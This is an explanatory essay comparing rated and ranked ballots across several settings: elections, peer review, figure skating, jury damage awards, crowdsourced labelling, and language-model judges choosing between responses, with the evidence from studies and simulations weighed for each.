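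Using k grades instead of two divides the number of voters needed by k − 1, so five grades would reduce the 10,000 to 2,500. The number needed doubles if the cut-offs are spread over the whole scale but all the options are in the top half, which could easily happen with a strong shortlist.

A rough ranking needs far fewer ratings. If each option only has to be within a few places of its true position, the number of voters can grow in proportion to n, and the total number of ratings in proportion to n log n, as with comparisons. Comparisons therefore have an advantage only for fine rankings, and the model probably exaggerates it. Villemaud and colleagues assume that anyone can tell which of two options is better, however close they are, but people make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

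### A language model as judge

A scale can also be much coarser in use than it looks. Developers often ask one language model to rate several responses from other models, then keep the highest-rated one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this practice on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, rated four responses to each prompt separately on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg then checked the judge's choices against reference scores included in the data.

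The judge used only about 20 different numbers and gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt, while the reference scores tied in only 16%. Choosing the top-rated response, with ties broken at random, achieved 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. Having only 20 numbers need not produce so many ties. Just 5% of pairs would have tied if the judge had used the numbers equally often and independently for each response, but it gave responses to the same prompt much the same rating.

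Landesberg also took 7,000 pairs and asked the same judge directly which response was better:

| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 60% | 75% | 21% |
| Direct comparison | 4% | 81% | 61% |

Landesberg included some easy pairs as a check, which raises the overall results. But when the judge's ratings tied and the reference scores did not, direct comparison still nearly always gave a verdict, and 78.5% of those verdicts were correct.

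A rough calculation suggests that ties explain about two thirds of the difference between the methods, and that the greater accuracy of direct comparison explains the rest. If all the gaps are the same size, being right 75% of the time brings half the gain of always being right. The ratings separated 40% of the pairs, so they should achieve about 20% of the possible gain, close to the actual 21%. If they had separated 96% of the pairs with the same accuracy, they would have achieved about 48%.

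Other results suggest that removing ties is not enough. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge rate every response five times and averaged the ratings. This reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Most of the equal ratings apparently did not hide a clear preference that repeated rating could reveal. Comparing two responses side by side may help the judge detect differences that it misses when it rates them one at a time.

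Direct comparison did not always do better than ratings. When GPT-5 compared all six pairs among four responses, it achieved 69% of the possible gain, against 80% with ratings. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12% with comparisons and 26% with ratings. Comparing every pair also used at least twice as much text. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, so they are weak evidence that ratings are better, but they are a good reason not to assume that the result for pairs holds for longer lists.

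The choice of judge also mattered a lot. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, five models using the same 0–100 scale achieved between 19% and 69% of the possible gain. Landesberg also rounded the original judge's ratings to 20 levels, found almost no change, and took this as evidence that coarseness is not the full explanation. But rounding could hardly have changed the result, since the judge was already using only about 20 numbers. The repeated ratings and the differences between judges are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

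### When win or lose is enough

More detailed answers can even make a ranking less accurate. In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) studied comparisons in which people say which of two options is better and by how much, for instance slightly or strongly. The options can then be ranked by adding up the stated margins, or by ignoring the margins and counting wins. Xu and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons, counting wins is more likely to put the options in the right order.

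Suppose the better option wins 60% of comparisons, and the margin is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, whichever option wins. The margins then contain no information about which option is better, but a few large ones can change which option has the higher total. Adding up the margins therefore takes about 28% more comparisons than counting wins to be equally sure of the right order. If the only margins are 1 and 2, it takes about 12% more. Ignoring the margins helps most when they vary widely.

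Like this example, the proof relies on the assumption in Xu and colleagues' model that the true gap between two options affects which one wins but not the stated margin. The margins are noise by construction, so it is not surprising that removing them helps. But if margins reflect how much people care, removing them can change the winner for the worse. Suppose the 60 voters of the mild majority say they slightly prefer A to B, and the other 40 say they strongly prefer B. Counting every preference equally elects A by 60 to 40. Counting a slight preference as 1 and a strong one as 2 elects B by 80 to 60, and B has more total utility.

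The result also requires a method that simply adds up the answers, no ties, and enough comparisons. In simulations with two nearly equal options, adding up the margins did better than counting wins when there were few comparisons, but counting wins overtook it as the number grew.

Xu and colleagues also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they took the difference between each user's two ratings, left out users who rated both the same, and used 70% of the differences to predict which film the remaining users preferred. Counting wins gave more accurate predictions than adding up the differences. However, the test only checked how many of the remaining users preferred each film, which favoured the method that counts users, so the result doesn't show that the sizes of the differences were meaningless.

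### Leaving disputed options unordered

A group can also give up part of the order deliberately. Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, propose leaving options unordered when too many voters disagree about them. Their method sorts the options into tiers and ranks one option above another only if they are in different tiers. When two options share a tier, the group makes no claim about which is better, and it does not imply that they are equally good.

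The group first chooses a dissent limit below 50%. When the method ranks one option above another, no more than this share of voters may prefer the opposite order or be indifferent. The method draws an arrow from X to Y whenever more than this share of voters prefer X to Y or are indifferent between them. If paths of arrows lead both from X to Y and from Y to X, the two options go into the same tier. The remaining arrows put the tiers in order. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that no other set of tiers orders more pairs without exceeding the limit.

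In the example with 60 and 40 voters, any limit below 40% puts all three options in one tier. Arrows run both ways between A and B and between A and C, so A has to share a tier with each, which puts B and C together even though all 100 voters prefer B to C. At a limit of 40%, the result switches to the majority's ranking, A over B over C. No limit puts B first, even when the majority only mildly prefers A, because the method counts how many voters disagree but ignores how strongly.

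Kadekodi and colleagues tried the method on five datasets. One contained five rankings of 20 US law schools. When the method could overrule up to two of the five rankings on any pair of schools, it sorted the schools into 15 tiers, with Stanford and Yale together at the top. In another dataset, 5,000 people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, and the method could produce a complete order only if it could overrule up to 48% of the people on any pair. An ordinary ranking of the sushi would not show that nearly half the people disagreed with some part of it.

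The order of tiers is also stable. When the researchers dropped or reversed 10% of the individual preferences, no order between tiers reversed in any dataset, while the Borda count and other standard rules reversed some pairs. Adding an option can merge tiers, but it can't reverse the order of two existing options. Adding near-copies of A therefore can't move A from below B to above it, though it can under the Borda count.

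However, the method may not produce a decision. A committee with money for three grants may find that no limit leaves exactly three proposals in the top tier. This is also a problem for elections, which have to produce a winner. Missing data make it worse. The method treats a missing preference as indifference, which counts against both possible orders, so it never claims an order that the missing answers could overturn. If many preferences are missing, all the options may end up in a single tier.

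## Whether ratings add noise when people dispute the criterion

Two voters may order the same options differently because they value different things, or because one of them was tired that afternoon. Their ratings may differ for a further reason: one of them may simply be more generous with high marks. Supporters of rankings often argue that ratings mix all of this together, and that the mixture is worst when people dispute what they are rating. The argument has three premises:

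1. A rating reflects the option's merit, but also the voter's use of the scale, the voter's own reading of the criterion, and passing noise such as mood or fatigue.
2. Adding up ratings carries all of these into the result.
3. A ranking removes the voter's use of the scale.

The conclusion is that rankings give a less noisy result. A simple model helps to test it:

rating = leniency + stretch × (merit + reading + noise)

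Merit is how good the option is on the group's average understanding of the criterion. Reading is how much the voter's own understanding of the criterion raises or lowers the option. Noise is whatever would change if the same voter judged the same option again. Leniency is a constant the voter adds to every rating. Stretch, which is always positive, is how widely the voter spreads the ratings. Differences between voters in leniency and stretch are *miscalibration*.

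Suppose a paper has a merit of 6, and a reviewer adds 1 because they love novelty but subtracts 0.5 because they are in a bad mood. With no leniency and a stretch of 1, the rating is 6.5. With a leniency of 4 and a stretch of 0.5, the same opinion becomes a rating of 7.25 (4 + 0.5 × 6.5). *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a simpler model, used by the Swiss National Science Foundation and many others, that includes only merit, leniency and noise. In that model, a reviewer's unusually strong preference for novelty counts as noise.

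### Differences of scale

The third premise is correct. Leniency and stretch change a voter's ratings without changing their order, so they cannot affect that voter's ranking. If every voter rates every option, stretch can still change which option has the highest total, but leniency cannot, just as adding a constant to some voters' utilities did not change which option had the largest sum.

Leniency does affect the result when different people rate different options, as in peer review. In 2016 the machine learning conference NeurIPS asked reviewers to give a 3 or better to the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave such a score, according to a survey cited in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). A paper whose reviewers followed the instruction was at a disadvantage. Small differences in ratings can change a decision. Reviewers for ICLR 2026, a similar conference, gave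 overall ratings in steps of 2 from 0 to 10. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) estimates that if the conference had simply accepted the papers with the highest average ratings, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's rating by a single step would have flipped about 30% of decisions.

Rankings have a different problem here, because one reviewer's first choice from a weak batch may be worse than another's last choice from a strong batch. Subtracting each reviewer's average from their ratings has the same drawback. Suppose merit and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and leniency has a standard deviation of 0.5. Two papers whose merits differ by 1 are each rated by one reviewer, a different one for each paper. The raw ratings put them in the right order 74% of the time. Subtracting each reviewer's average lowers this to 72% if each reviewer rates five papers, because an average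 of five depends heavily on which papers the reviewer happened to get. If each reviewer rates 80, as in the Swiss grant process, the figure rises to 76%. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) reports that John Langford, programme chair of the ICML conference in 2012, tried adjustments of this kind and "generally found it significantly harmful".

Another remedy uses rankings to correct the ratings. Authors with several submissions rank their own papers, and the conference adjusts the reviewers' ratings to fit that order. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) reports that this reduced the ratings' error in an experiment at ICML 2023, and that ICML adopted it for 2026. The method cannot correct for stricter reviewing across a whole research area, since most authors do not submit to every area.

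### Differences over the criterion

Asking people for rankings instead of ratings doesn't remove differences in how they interpret the criterion. Suppose two reviewers agree that paper X deserves 9 for novelty and 5 for soundness, and paper Y 5 for novelty and 8 for soundness. If the first reviewer gives novelty 70% of the weight and the second gives soundness 70%, the first will rank X higher and the second will rank Y higher.

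| Reviewer | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values novelty | 7.8 | 5.9 | X, Y |
| Values soundness | 6.2 | 7.1 | Y, X |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.5 | Tie |

These reviewers use the scale identically, so ranking removes no miscalibration. It only discards the information that the first reviewer sees a bigger gap than the second does.

Whether the reading term is noise depends on the purpose. Someone asked to count spelling mistakes who also counts grammatical ones has made an error. In a presidential election, there is no correct reading, and voters' different readings are the preferences that the election is meant to combine. Peer review lies in between. A conference wants its community's view of what matters, but three reviewers can easily be an unrepresentative sample of that community, whether they give ratings or rankings.

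### Near-ties

Ranking can even increase the noise, because it gives a near-tie the same weight as a clear win. Suppose two judges each rate A at 8.0 and B at 8.1, a difference that could easily reverse if they rated again, and a third rates A at 9 and B at 6. B wins by two judges to one, although A's average is 8.3 and B's is 7.4.

The size of this effect depends on the kind of noise. Suppose A is slightly better than B, and each judge's estimate of the gap follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is about three times the true gap. The table shows how often each method puts A first. In the second row, one of the nine judges is ten times as noisy as the others.

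| Panel | Highest average rating | Majority of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Nine steady judges | 82% | 77% |
| Eight steady judges and one erratic judge | 60% | 75% |

When judges are steady, ranking discards useful information. In large panels of such judges, counting preferences between two close options takes about 57% more judges than averaging ratings does for the same accuracy. Xu and colleagues found the reverse, but in their model the stated margins contained no information about merit. Ranking helps when a judge is erratic, because it limits that judge's influence to one vote. Whether rankings are less noisy than ratings therefore depends on how people make mistakes, which is an empirical question.

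### Outrage and dollars

A scale can add a lot of noise to people's judgments, as research on punitive damages shows. US juries award these damages to punish a defendant rather than to compensate a victim. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein asked people eligible for jury service to judge personal injury cases. Respondents rated how outrageous the defendant's actions were and how severe the punishment should be, and set an award in dollars. *Assessing Punitive Damages with Notes on Cognition and Valuation in Law*, by Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, reports that the outrage and punishment ratings used a scale from 0 to 6 and were fairly uniform across race, age, education, wealth and gender. The dollar awards were erratic, even when the researchers combined individual answers into synthetic juries of 12.

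In a further study with over 500 mock juries and more than 3,000 people, Kahneman and colleagues found that deliberation widened the spread of awards, making large ones much larger and small ones smaller.

Dollar awards have no upper limit, and jurors have no guide to how many dollars a "severe" punishment is. In the model's terms, the jurors largely agreed on merit but had very different stretches. If 11 jurors would award $100,000 and the twelfth $10 million, the average is $925,000, while the median is still $100,000.

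This is strong support for the premise that a scale can add noise. But the stable judgments in these studies were ratings too, so the evidence favours bounded scales over open-ended ones, not rankings over ratings. It is a reason for caution about the amounts of money that Whitfill and Slocum collected from their labellers. It also cannot show what happens when people dispute the criterion, because these jurors largely agreed about it. (Exxon, a company with an interest in limiting such awards, funded the research.)

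### Asking people to compare

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested comparisons against ratings in seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, each assigned at random to one of two versions. In one version, workers gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities. In the other, they saw the items in pairs and chose the one with the larger number.

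The researchers made the results comparable by turning each worker's numbers into comparisons between consecutive items and counting a tie as half an error. Two tasks, on advertising taglines and search results, had no correct answers, so the table shows how often workers disagreed with each other on them.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
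|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

In every task, workers made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them. Fixed differences in how workers used the scale cannot explain this, because the researchers compared each worker's scores only with that worker's other scores. This removes the effect of some workers scoring higher or spreading their scores more widely than others. The extra errors must come from ties or from noisier judgments. People apparently do not compare two items by first working out a score for each, so the noise term in the model depends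 on whether they are asked to score or compare. This supports rankings for a reason the original argument does not mention, because it concerns how people answer rather than how a rule combines their answers.

A rating contains more information than a single comparison, so comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give a worse final estimate. For three tasks, Shah and his co-authors repeatedly drew five workers from each version and estimated the true values from their answers. Comparisons gave a better order in all three. Measured by average squared error, which also reflects the sizes of the gaps, comparisons were far better for distances (0.17 against 0.33) and somewhat better for piano notes (0.44 against 0.51). Ratings had a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference is far too small to matter given how much the results varied between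 draws.

Shah and colleagues also proved that, with enough data, the choice between the two methods depends on how noisy each one is, not on the number of items or answers. The theorem does not show the noise threshold at which the better choice changes, because its upper and lower bounds on the error from comparisons differ by a factor of at least 400,000. They advise trying both methods on a few questions with known answers.

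In a survey about values, someone can rate honesty, obedience and curiosity as all very important in a child, but a ranking forces them to choose. That is useful if they have a preference and didn't bother to express it. If the three are equally important to them, the forced order is noise. One compromise is to use both formats. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) suggests using low-effort ratings to get a rough picture of all the options and higher-effort comparisons to separate the best ones.

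### Reviewers who weigh criteria differently

Disputes over the criterion need a different remedy. In 2013 the artificial intelligence conference AAAI asked reviewers to rate papers from 1 to 6 on eight criteria, including clarity, novelty and technical quality, and told them how to turn these ratings into an overall recommendation. A paper deserved a strong accept if it had a 5 or 6 on any criterion and no 1s. The organizers wanted exciting papers even if they were imperfect, but a dull paper with very clear writing could also qualify. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) report in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* that many reviewers ignored the instructions.

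One proposed method learns how to weigh the criteria from the reviewers instead of prescribing weights. It looks for a single rule that turns criterion ratings into a recommendation. The rule must never give a paper a lower recommendation than another paper if the first is rated at least as high on every criterion. Among all such rules, the method picks the one with the smallest total difference from the recommendations reviewers gave, then applies it to every review.

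In the simplest case, all reviewers read every paper and agree on its criterion ratings. The rule then gives each paper the median of its recommendations. If three reviewers agree that a paper is novel but unsound and recommend 8, 7 and 3, it gets 7. One reviewer's unusual view of what matters no longer counts against the paper.

Noothigattu and his co-authors prove that, within a family of similar methods, only this method meets three conditions in that simple case. The conditions are that the method agrees with reviewers when they are unanimous, that a paper with better recommendations never ends up with a lower overall one, and that no reviewer can pull the outcome closer to their own view by misreporting. *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022) disputes how they formulated the conditions and finds that modified versions of the first two can still hold, but not a modified version of the third.

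Applied to 9,197 reviews from the 2017 IJCAI conference, the method would have accepted 79.2% of the papers that the conference accepted, so different weightings may have affected about a fifth of the places. The overlap cannot show which selection was better, because nobody knows the papers' true merit and the method assumes that reviewers mean the same thing by a 4 for novelty. Correcting for different weightings takes more than a ranking of papers, because ranking X above Y doesn't show whether the reviewer preferred X for its novelty or its soundness.

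### Can ratings help when nobody knows the scales?

Wang and Shah proved that ratings can contain useful information beyond their order even when voters' scales are unknown, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. Suppose two reviewers each rate one of two papers, and a coin toss decides who gets which. Nobody has compared the papers, so any rule that uses only rankings is no better than a guess and is right half the time. Picking the paper with the higher rating may be no better, since one reviewer may always give higher ratings than the other.

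Wang and Shah assume only that each reviewer would give the better paper a higher rating than the worse one. One version of their rule works like this:

1. Find the gap D between the two ratings.
2. Calculate w = D/(1 + D), which rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows.
3. Choose the higher-rated paper with probability (1 + w)/2, and otherwise choose the other one.

Suppose the papers are worth 0.8 and 0.3. One reviewer reports these values exactly and the other adds 1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the ratings are 1.8 and 0.3. The better paper leads by 1.5, so the rule picks it 80% of the time. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the ratings are 0.8 and 1.3. The worse paper leads by 0.5, so the rule picks it 67% of the time and is right the other 33%. On average, the rule is right 56.7% of the time.

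The rule works because the lenient reviewer's lead is always larger when that reviewer has the better paper. The rule is therefore more likely to pick the higher-rated paper when that paper is better (80% here) than when it is worse (67%). Its success rate is 50% plus half the difference between these two probabilities. The difference is positive for any pair of scales, but it can be arbitrarily small. If the lenient reviewer adds 100 instead of 1, the rule is right 50.002% of the time.

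Wang and Shah also prove that no deterministic rule can beat guessing in every case. They extend their randomised rule to larger panels by pairing off the reviewers, applying the rule to each pair and taking a majority vote. For longer lists, their method keeps every order that the reviewers' comparisons establish and uses the ratings only to settle some of the neighbouring pairs that remain open. If all true rankings are equally likely beforehand, this method beats every method that uses only the rankings.

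When the reviewers are well calibrated, the rule with this guarantee is less accurate than always picking the higher rating, which would be right every time. In simulations with random papers, the rule was right only about 62% of the time with calibrated reviewers, and about 55% when one reviewer added 1. A conference would also find it hard to explain to authors that it had used a weighted coin toss to reject their paper.

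The theorem answers the claim that uncalibrated ratings contain nothing beyond their order, but it does not settle the dispute about noise. It assumes that asking for ratings does not make people's judgments worse, whereas the Mechanical Turk workers made more errors when they gave numbers. Wang and Shah accept that this happens in quick tasks, but they have in mind slower ones such as peer review. The theorem also assumes that each paper has one true value, so it does not cover reviewers who disagree about what makes a paper good.

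### Figure skating: from placements to points

Figure skating has tried both approaches. At the 2002 Winter Olympics, the French judge Marie-Reine Le Gougne said that her federation had pressed her to favour a Russian pair in exchange for Russian support in the ice dance. She later retracted the claim. The scandal led the International Skating Union to change how it scored competitions.

Under the old system, each judge's marks served only to rank the skaters, and majority rule decided the placements. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* notes that the public could see each judge's marks. A judge gained no extra influence by putting a rival far behind instead of just behind. But in a 5–4 contest, one judge who reversed two skaters could change the winner.

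The new system adds up points, and *Taste or Strategy?* (Liu and Shen, 2026) describes its current form. A technical panel identifies each jump, spin or other element, which determines its base value. The judges, usually nine, mark how well the skater performed each element, from −5 to +5, and rate broader qualities such as composition on a scale up to 10. For each item, the system drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest. When Mikhail Shaidorov did a quadruple flip at the 2026 Olympics in Milan, five judges gave it 3 and four gave it 2. After the system dropped a 3 and a 2, the average was 2.57, which added 2.83 points to the base value of 11.

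Fixed base values leave judges less room to weigh the elements differently. Dropping extreme marks stops one judge from adding 50 points to a favourite, but it does little against moderate bias. If honest marks run from 70 to 80 and a judge raises a 74 to a 77, the system keeps the mark and the bias counts in full. Even when the system drops a biased mark, it keeps the next-highest one, which it would otherwise have dropped. Liu and Shen calculate that dropping extreme marks leaves about 97% of the effect that a typical judge's bias towards a compatriot would have on a plain average of all nine marks. For a judge at the 95th percentile of bias, it leaves 87.5%.

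The free dance in Milan shows how the two systems can disagree. A French couple beat an American couple by 0.97 points. The French judge had the French couple 7.71 points ahead, while five of the other eight judges preferred the Americans. In a plain average, that one judge's gap is worth 0.86 points. By majority comparison the Americans would have won the segment. (An American judge was also on the panel, and the judges might have marked differently under other rules.)

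Bias did not fall after the reform. *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, compared 16 competitions from 2000 to 2002 with 23 from 2002 to 2004 and found that the advantage of having a compatriot on the panel had slightly increased. But the ISU had also begun to hide which judge gave which mark, hoping to make vote trading harder. This also made it harder for outsiders to catch biased judges, so the increase cannot be blamed on points alone. The choice of judges may also cause bias. Dartmouth's *Ski Jumping Gets Olympic Judging Right* (2014) quotes Zitzewitz on his finding that skating's national federations selected the most biased judges, while ski jumping's international federation selected the least biased.

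The ISU ended anonymous judging in 2016, which let Liu and Shen study ten seasons of marks from 620 judges. On average, judges rated compatriots 1.73% of the scale higher than the rest of the panel did. This gap fell from 2.43% in the first two seasons to 1.44% in the last five, while the ISU kept adding up points. The drops coincided with suspensions of biased judges and closer statistical checks, although the ISU also changed the marking scales in this period. Monitoring is a more likely explanation for the decline than the choice between placements and points.

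The premium was generally largest where marks depend most on a judge's interpretation, such as composition and choreographed step sequences. Some of it may therefore be a shared national taste, which would belong in the model's reading term. But the premium also falls for skaters who start later, even when the start order is random, which taste cannot explain. Liu and Shen conclude that at least a fifth of the premium has a cause other than taste, and that part of it is strategic.

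Honest disagreement among judges can also change who wins. Liu and Shen simulated the panels that the draw could have produced in Milan. With unbiased judges who disagreed as much as the real ones did, a different couple won the ice dance title in about a third of the redraws. Including the estimated biases raised that to about 45%. The men's winner never changed, because he had won by more than ten points. Liu and Shen suggest keeping judges from the leading skaters' federations off the panel. That would remove much of the bias in a close contest, but the winner would still often depend on which judges were drawn.

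## Whether rated ballots choose better winners

Supporters of score voting argue that it chooses better winners than any ranking method. They may mean that it produces more utility when voters are honest, that it still does so when they vote strategically, or that organisations that hold elections prefer it. Strategic voting matters because an election has to count dishonest ballots, whereas a skating federation can suspend a biased judge. The evidence differs for each claim.

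### How a simulated election works

Researchers cannot observe how much utility each candidate in a real election would have brought, so they simulate electorates with known utilities, run the same election under several voting rules and compare the winners.

The simplest way to simulate an electorate is to draw each voter's utility for each candidate at random. This makes all the candidates about equally popular, so results are unrealistically close. A spatial model instead derives utilities from the distances between voters' and candidates' political positions. If the positions follow a bell curve, majority cycles almost never occur. Other simulations group voters into clusters with similar views, or take utilities from surveys in which people rate politicians.

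The simulated voters then need instructions for filling in a ballot. Honest ranking is straightforward, but honest rating is ambiguous because a voter may or may not stretch the ratings to fill the scale. For approval voting, researchers often assume that honest voters approve every candidate they like more than the average candidate.

The usual measure of success compares the winner with a candidate picked at random:

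efficiency = (winner's welfare − average candidate's welfare) / (best candidate's welfare − average candidate's welfare)

A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100%, and a random choice scores 0% on average. In the mild majority, the candidates' total utilities are 60 for A, 94 for B and 20 for C, with an average of 58. Electing A has an efficiency of (60 − 58)/(94 − 58), or 6%, even though A's total utility is 64% of B's. For a whole simulation, researchers average the total utilities over many elections before dividing.

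The Center for Election Science calls this measure *voter satisfaction efficiency*. An older measure, *Bayesian regret*, is the average welfare lost by not electing the best candidate. A rule's efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of its regret to the regret of a random choice.

### Results with honest voters

Samuel Merrill's influential 1984 comparison of voting methods used both random utilities and a spatial model. With five candidates and random utilities, the Borda count had an efficiency of about 94%, approval voting 89%, instant-runoff voting 82% and plurality 69%. Merrill did not test score voting.

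Warren Smith, a mathematician who campaigns for score voting, added score voting in a much larger study. *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* gives typical regrets from elections with five candidates. Shentrup converts them to percentages in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index*. In the table, "random" means random utilities for 20 voters, and "issues" means 50 voters whose utilities depend on two issues.

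| Rule | Honest, random | Honest, issues | Strategic, random | Strategic, issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 97% | 95% | 79% | 77% |
| Borda count | 91% | 90% | 53% | 52% |
| Approval voting | 86% | 84% | 79% | 77% |
| A Condorcet rule | 85% | 85% | 43% | 41% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 78% | 76% | 39% | 39% |
| Plurality | 68% | 62% | 39% | 39% |

When voters are honest, score voting performs best in both settings. This is partly built in, because the measure is total utility and score voting adds up ratings derived from utilities. It falls short of 100% only because Smith's honest voters stretch their ratings to fill the scale.

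A later study by Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman, *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), shows how much this stretching matters. They used 610 German surveys from 1977 to 2008 in which people rated politicians. Treating the ratings as utilities, they simulated an election among every three politicians in each survey, for a total of 126,637 elections. They measured efficiency as the share of elections won by the candidate with the most utility.

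They also measured resistance to strategy. A rule resists strategy in an election if no group of voters who prefer another candidate to the one who wins under honest voting could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

| Rule | Elects the best candidate | Resists strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, ratings as given | 100% | 18% |
| Score voting, ratings stretched | 95.5% | 70% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 72% |
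| Borda count | 95.4% | 62% |
| Minimax | 95.2% | 85% |
| Condorcet-Hare | 95.2% | 98% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 94.5% | 98% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77% |

Minimax and Condorcet-Hare elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. In a cycle, minimax elects the option whose worst defeat is narrowest, and Condorcet-Hare uses instant-runoff voting.

The perfect result in the first row follows by definition, because the study uses the survey ratings as utilities and score voting adds up those same ratings. When every voter stretches their ratings to the full scale, score voting beats the Borda count by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most rules also had similar efficiency under the other sources of utilities that Green-Armytage and colleagues tried, though plurality was among the exceptions.

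The stretched version is probably closer to a real election, because voters who leave part of the scale unused give up influence. But someone who thinks people's raw ratings are comparable can fairly object that stretching discards real differences, and that the study's 95.5% therefore understates how well score voting could work with completely honest voters.

The gaps in Smith's results are wider partly because five candidates give a rule more chances to go wrong than three. Many elections should also be easy for any reasonable rule. In almost half of the simulated elections run by Jameson Quinn, a statistician who developed voter satisfaction efficiency, the Condorcet winner would also have won an honest plurality vote. In about 9%, the Condorcet winner would have come third in a plurality vote among the three strongest candidates, which is a serious problem for instant-runoff voting.

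More recent comparisons favour Condorcet rules. *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules*, published by the research company Mathematica, found that Condorcet rules consistently outperformed the others, with plurality and instant-runoff voting doing worse on every measure. It did not model strategic voting. With honest voters, then, rated ballots clearly beat plurality, but they have little or no lead over the best ranked methods unless voters use the rating scale in the same way.

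### Why strategic voters exaggerate

No rated ballot can eliminate strategic voting. Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if at least three options can win, no voter is a dictator and the rule does not involve chance, then some voters will not have a ballot that is best for them whatever the others do. The theorem covers every kind of ballot, including ratings. Kim (2013) notes in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules* that asking voters how strong their preferences are does not help in designing a rule under which honesty is always best.

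In the running example, score voting with honest ratings from 0 to 10 elects B by 940 to 600, because the majority prefers A only mildly. If the 60 voters who prefer A all rate B at 0, B drops to 400 and A wins. The other 40 cannot respond, because they already give B a 10 and A a 0. The same strategy works whenever the honest score winner is not the Condorcet winner. The majority who prefer the Condorcet winner to the score winner can rate the Condorcet winner 10 and everyone else 0, and the remaining voters cannot give any other candidate a higher total.

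In a large election, a voter's best strategy is usually to give each candidate either the top or the bottom rating. One extra point for candidate B matters only if B is about to tie with a rival. With a million voters, B is practically as likely to be four points behind a rival as three, so each extra point is worth as much as the one before. A voter who benefits from giving B the first point therefore benefits from giving all ten.

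A voter in the mild majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0. This voter gains 0.9 if extra points for B make B beat C, but loses 0.1 if they make B beat A. The voter should therefore give B a 10 if a near-tie between B and C is more than a ninth as likely as one between A and B, and otherwise a 0. A voter in the keen majority, who values B at 0.1, should give B a 10 only if a near-tie between B and C is more than nine times as likely as one between A and B.

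Strength of preference therefore still affects strategic ballots when voters are unsure who the frontrunners are. If more than 20 of the 60 fear C enough to give B a 10, B wins. If polls show that C has no chance, none of the 60 has a reason to help B, and A wins even if they only slightly prefer A.

*Preference intensity representation* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2014) gives a general condition for two rules to be strategically equivalent in large elections, which score voting and approval voting meet. A ballot that gives A 10, B 4 and C 0 has the same effect on average as one that gives A 10, C 0, and B either 10 with a 40% chance or 0 otherwise. The finer scale therefore adds no new extreme ballots. In a small electorate, voters may have good reason to use the middle of the scale, but the earlier working paper *Overstating* found that even there, adding grades does not significantly change which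 candidates can win.

### How much damage strategy does

Smith's results for strategic voters seem to favour rated ballots strongly. With random utilities, score voting falls from 97% to 79%, while the Condorcet rule falls from 85% to 43% and instant-runoff voting from 78% to 39%. The website's conclusion is that replacing plurality with score voting would be at least as large an improvement as the invention of democracy.

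These results depend heavily on how the simulation chooses the frontrunners. Instant-runoff voting and plurality both have a regret of 0.91522, as expected from a majority vote between two candidates picked at random. With 20 voters and utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, such a vote improves on a random winner by about 0.587 on average, and the improvement in the table is 0.58696. The strategic voters thus behave as if only two arbitrary candidates could win, and under these two rules this ensures that one of them does. With a rated ballot, voters can also give top ratings to other candidates they like, so a better candidate can still win.

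This shows a real advantage of rated ballots, which let voters support a frontrunner without abandoning their favourite. The size of this advantage is much less certain, because real frontrunners usually have substantial support already. Quinn raised a similar problem with his own strategic results for instant-runoff voting in the discussion *Simplified VSE graph* (2017). He wrote that universal strategic voting could happen under plurality but was unlikely under instant-runoff voting, because ordinary people would never think of the strategy he had simulated.

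The resistance figures from the German surveys, by contrast, favor instant-runoff voting over score voting. Strategic voting could have changed the honest result in 82% of elections under score voting, against 2% under instant-runoff voting. An earlier study, *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013), also found instant-runoff voting the least vulnerable of eight rules, with approval voting and score voting among the most vulnerable.

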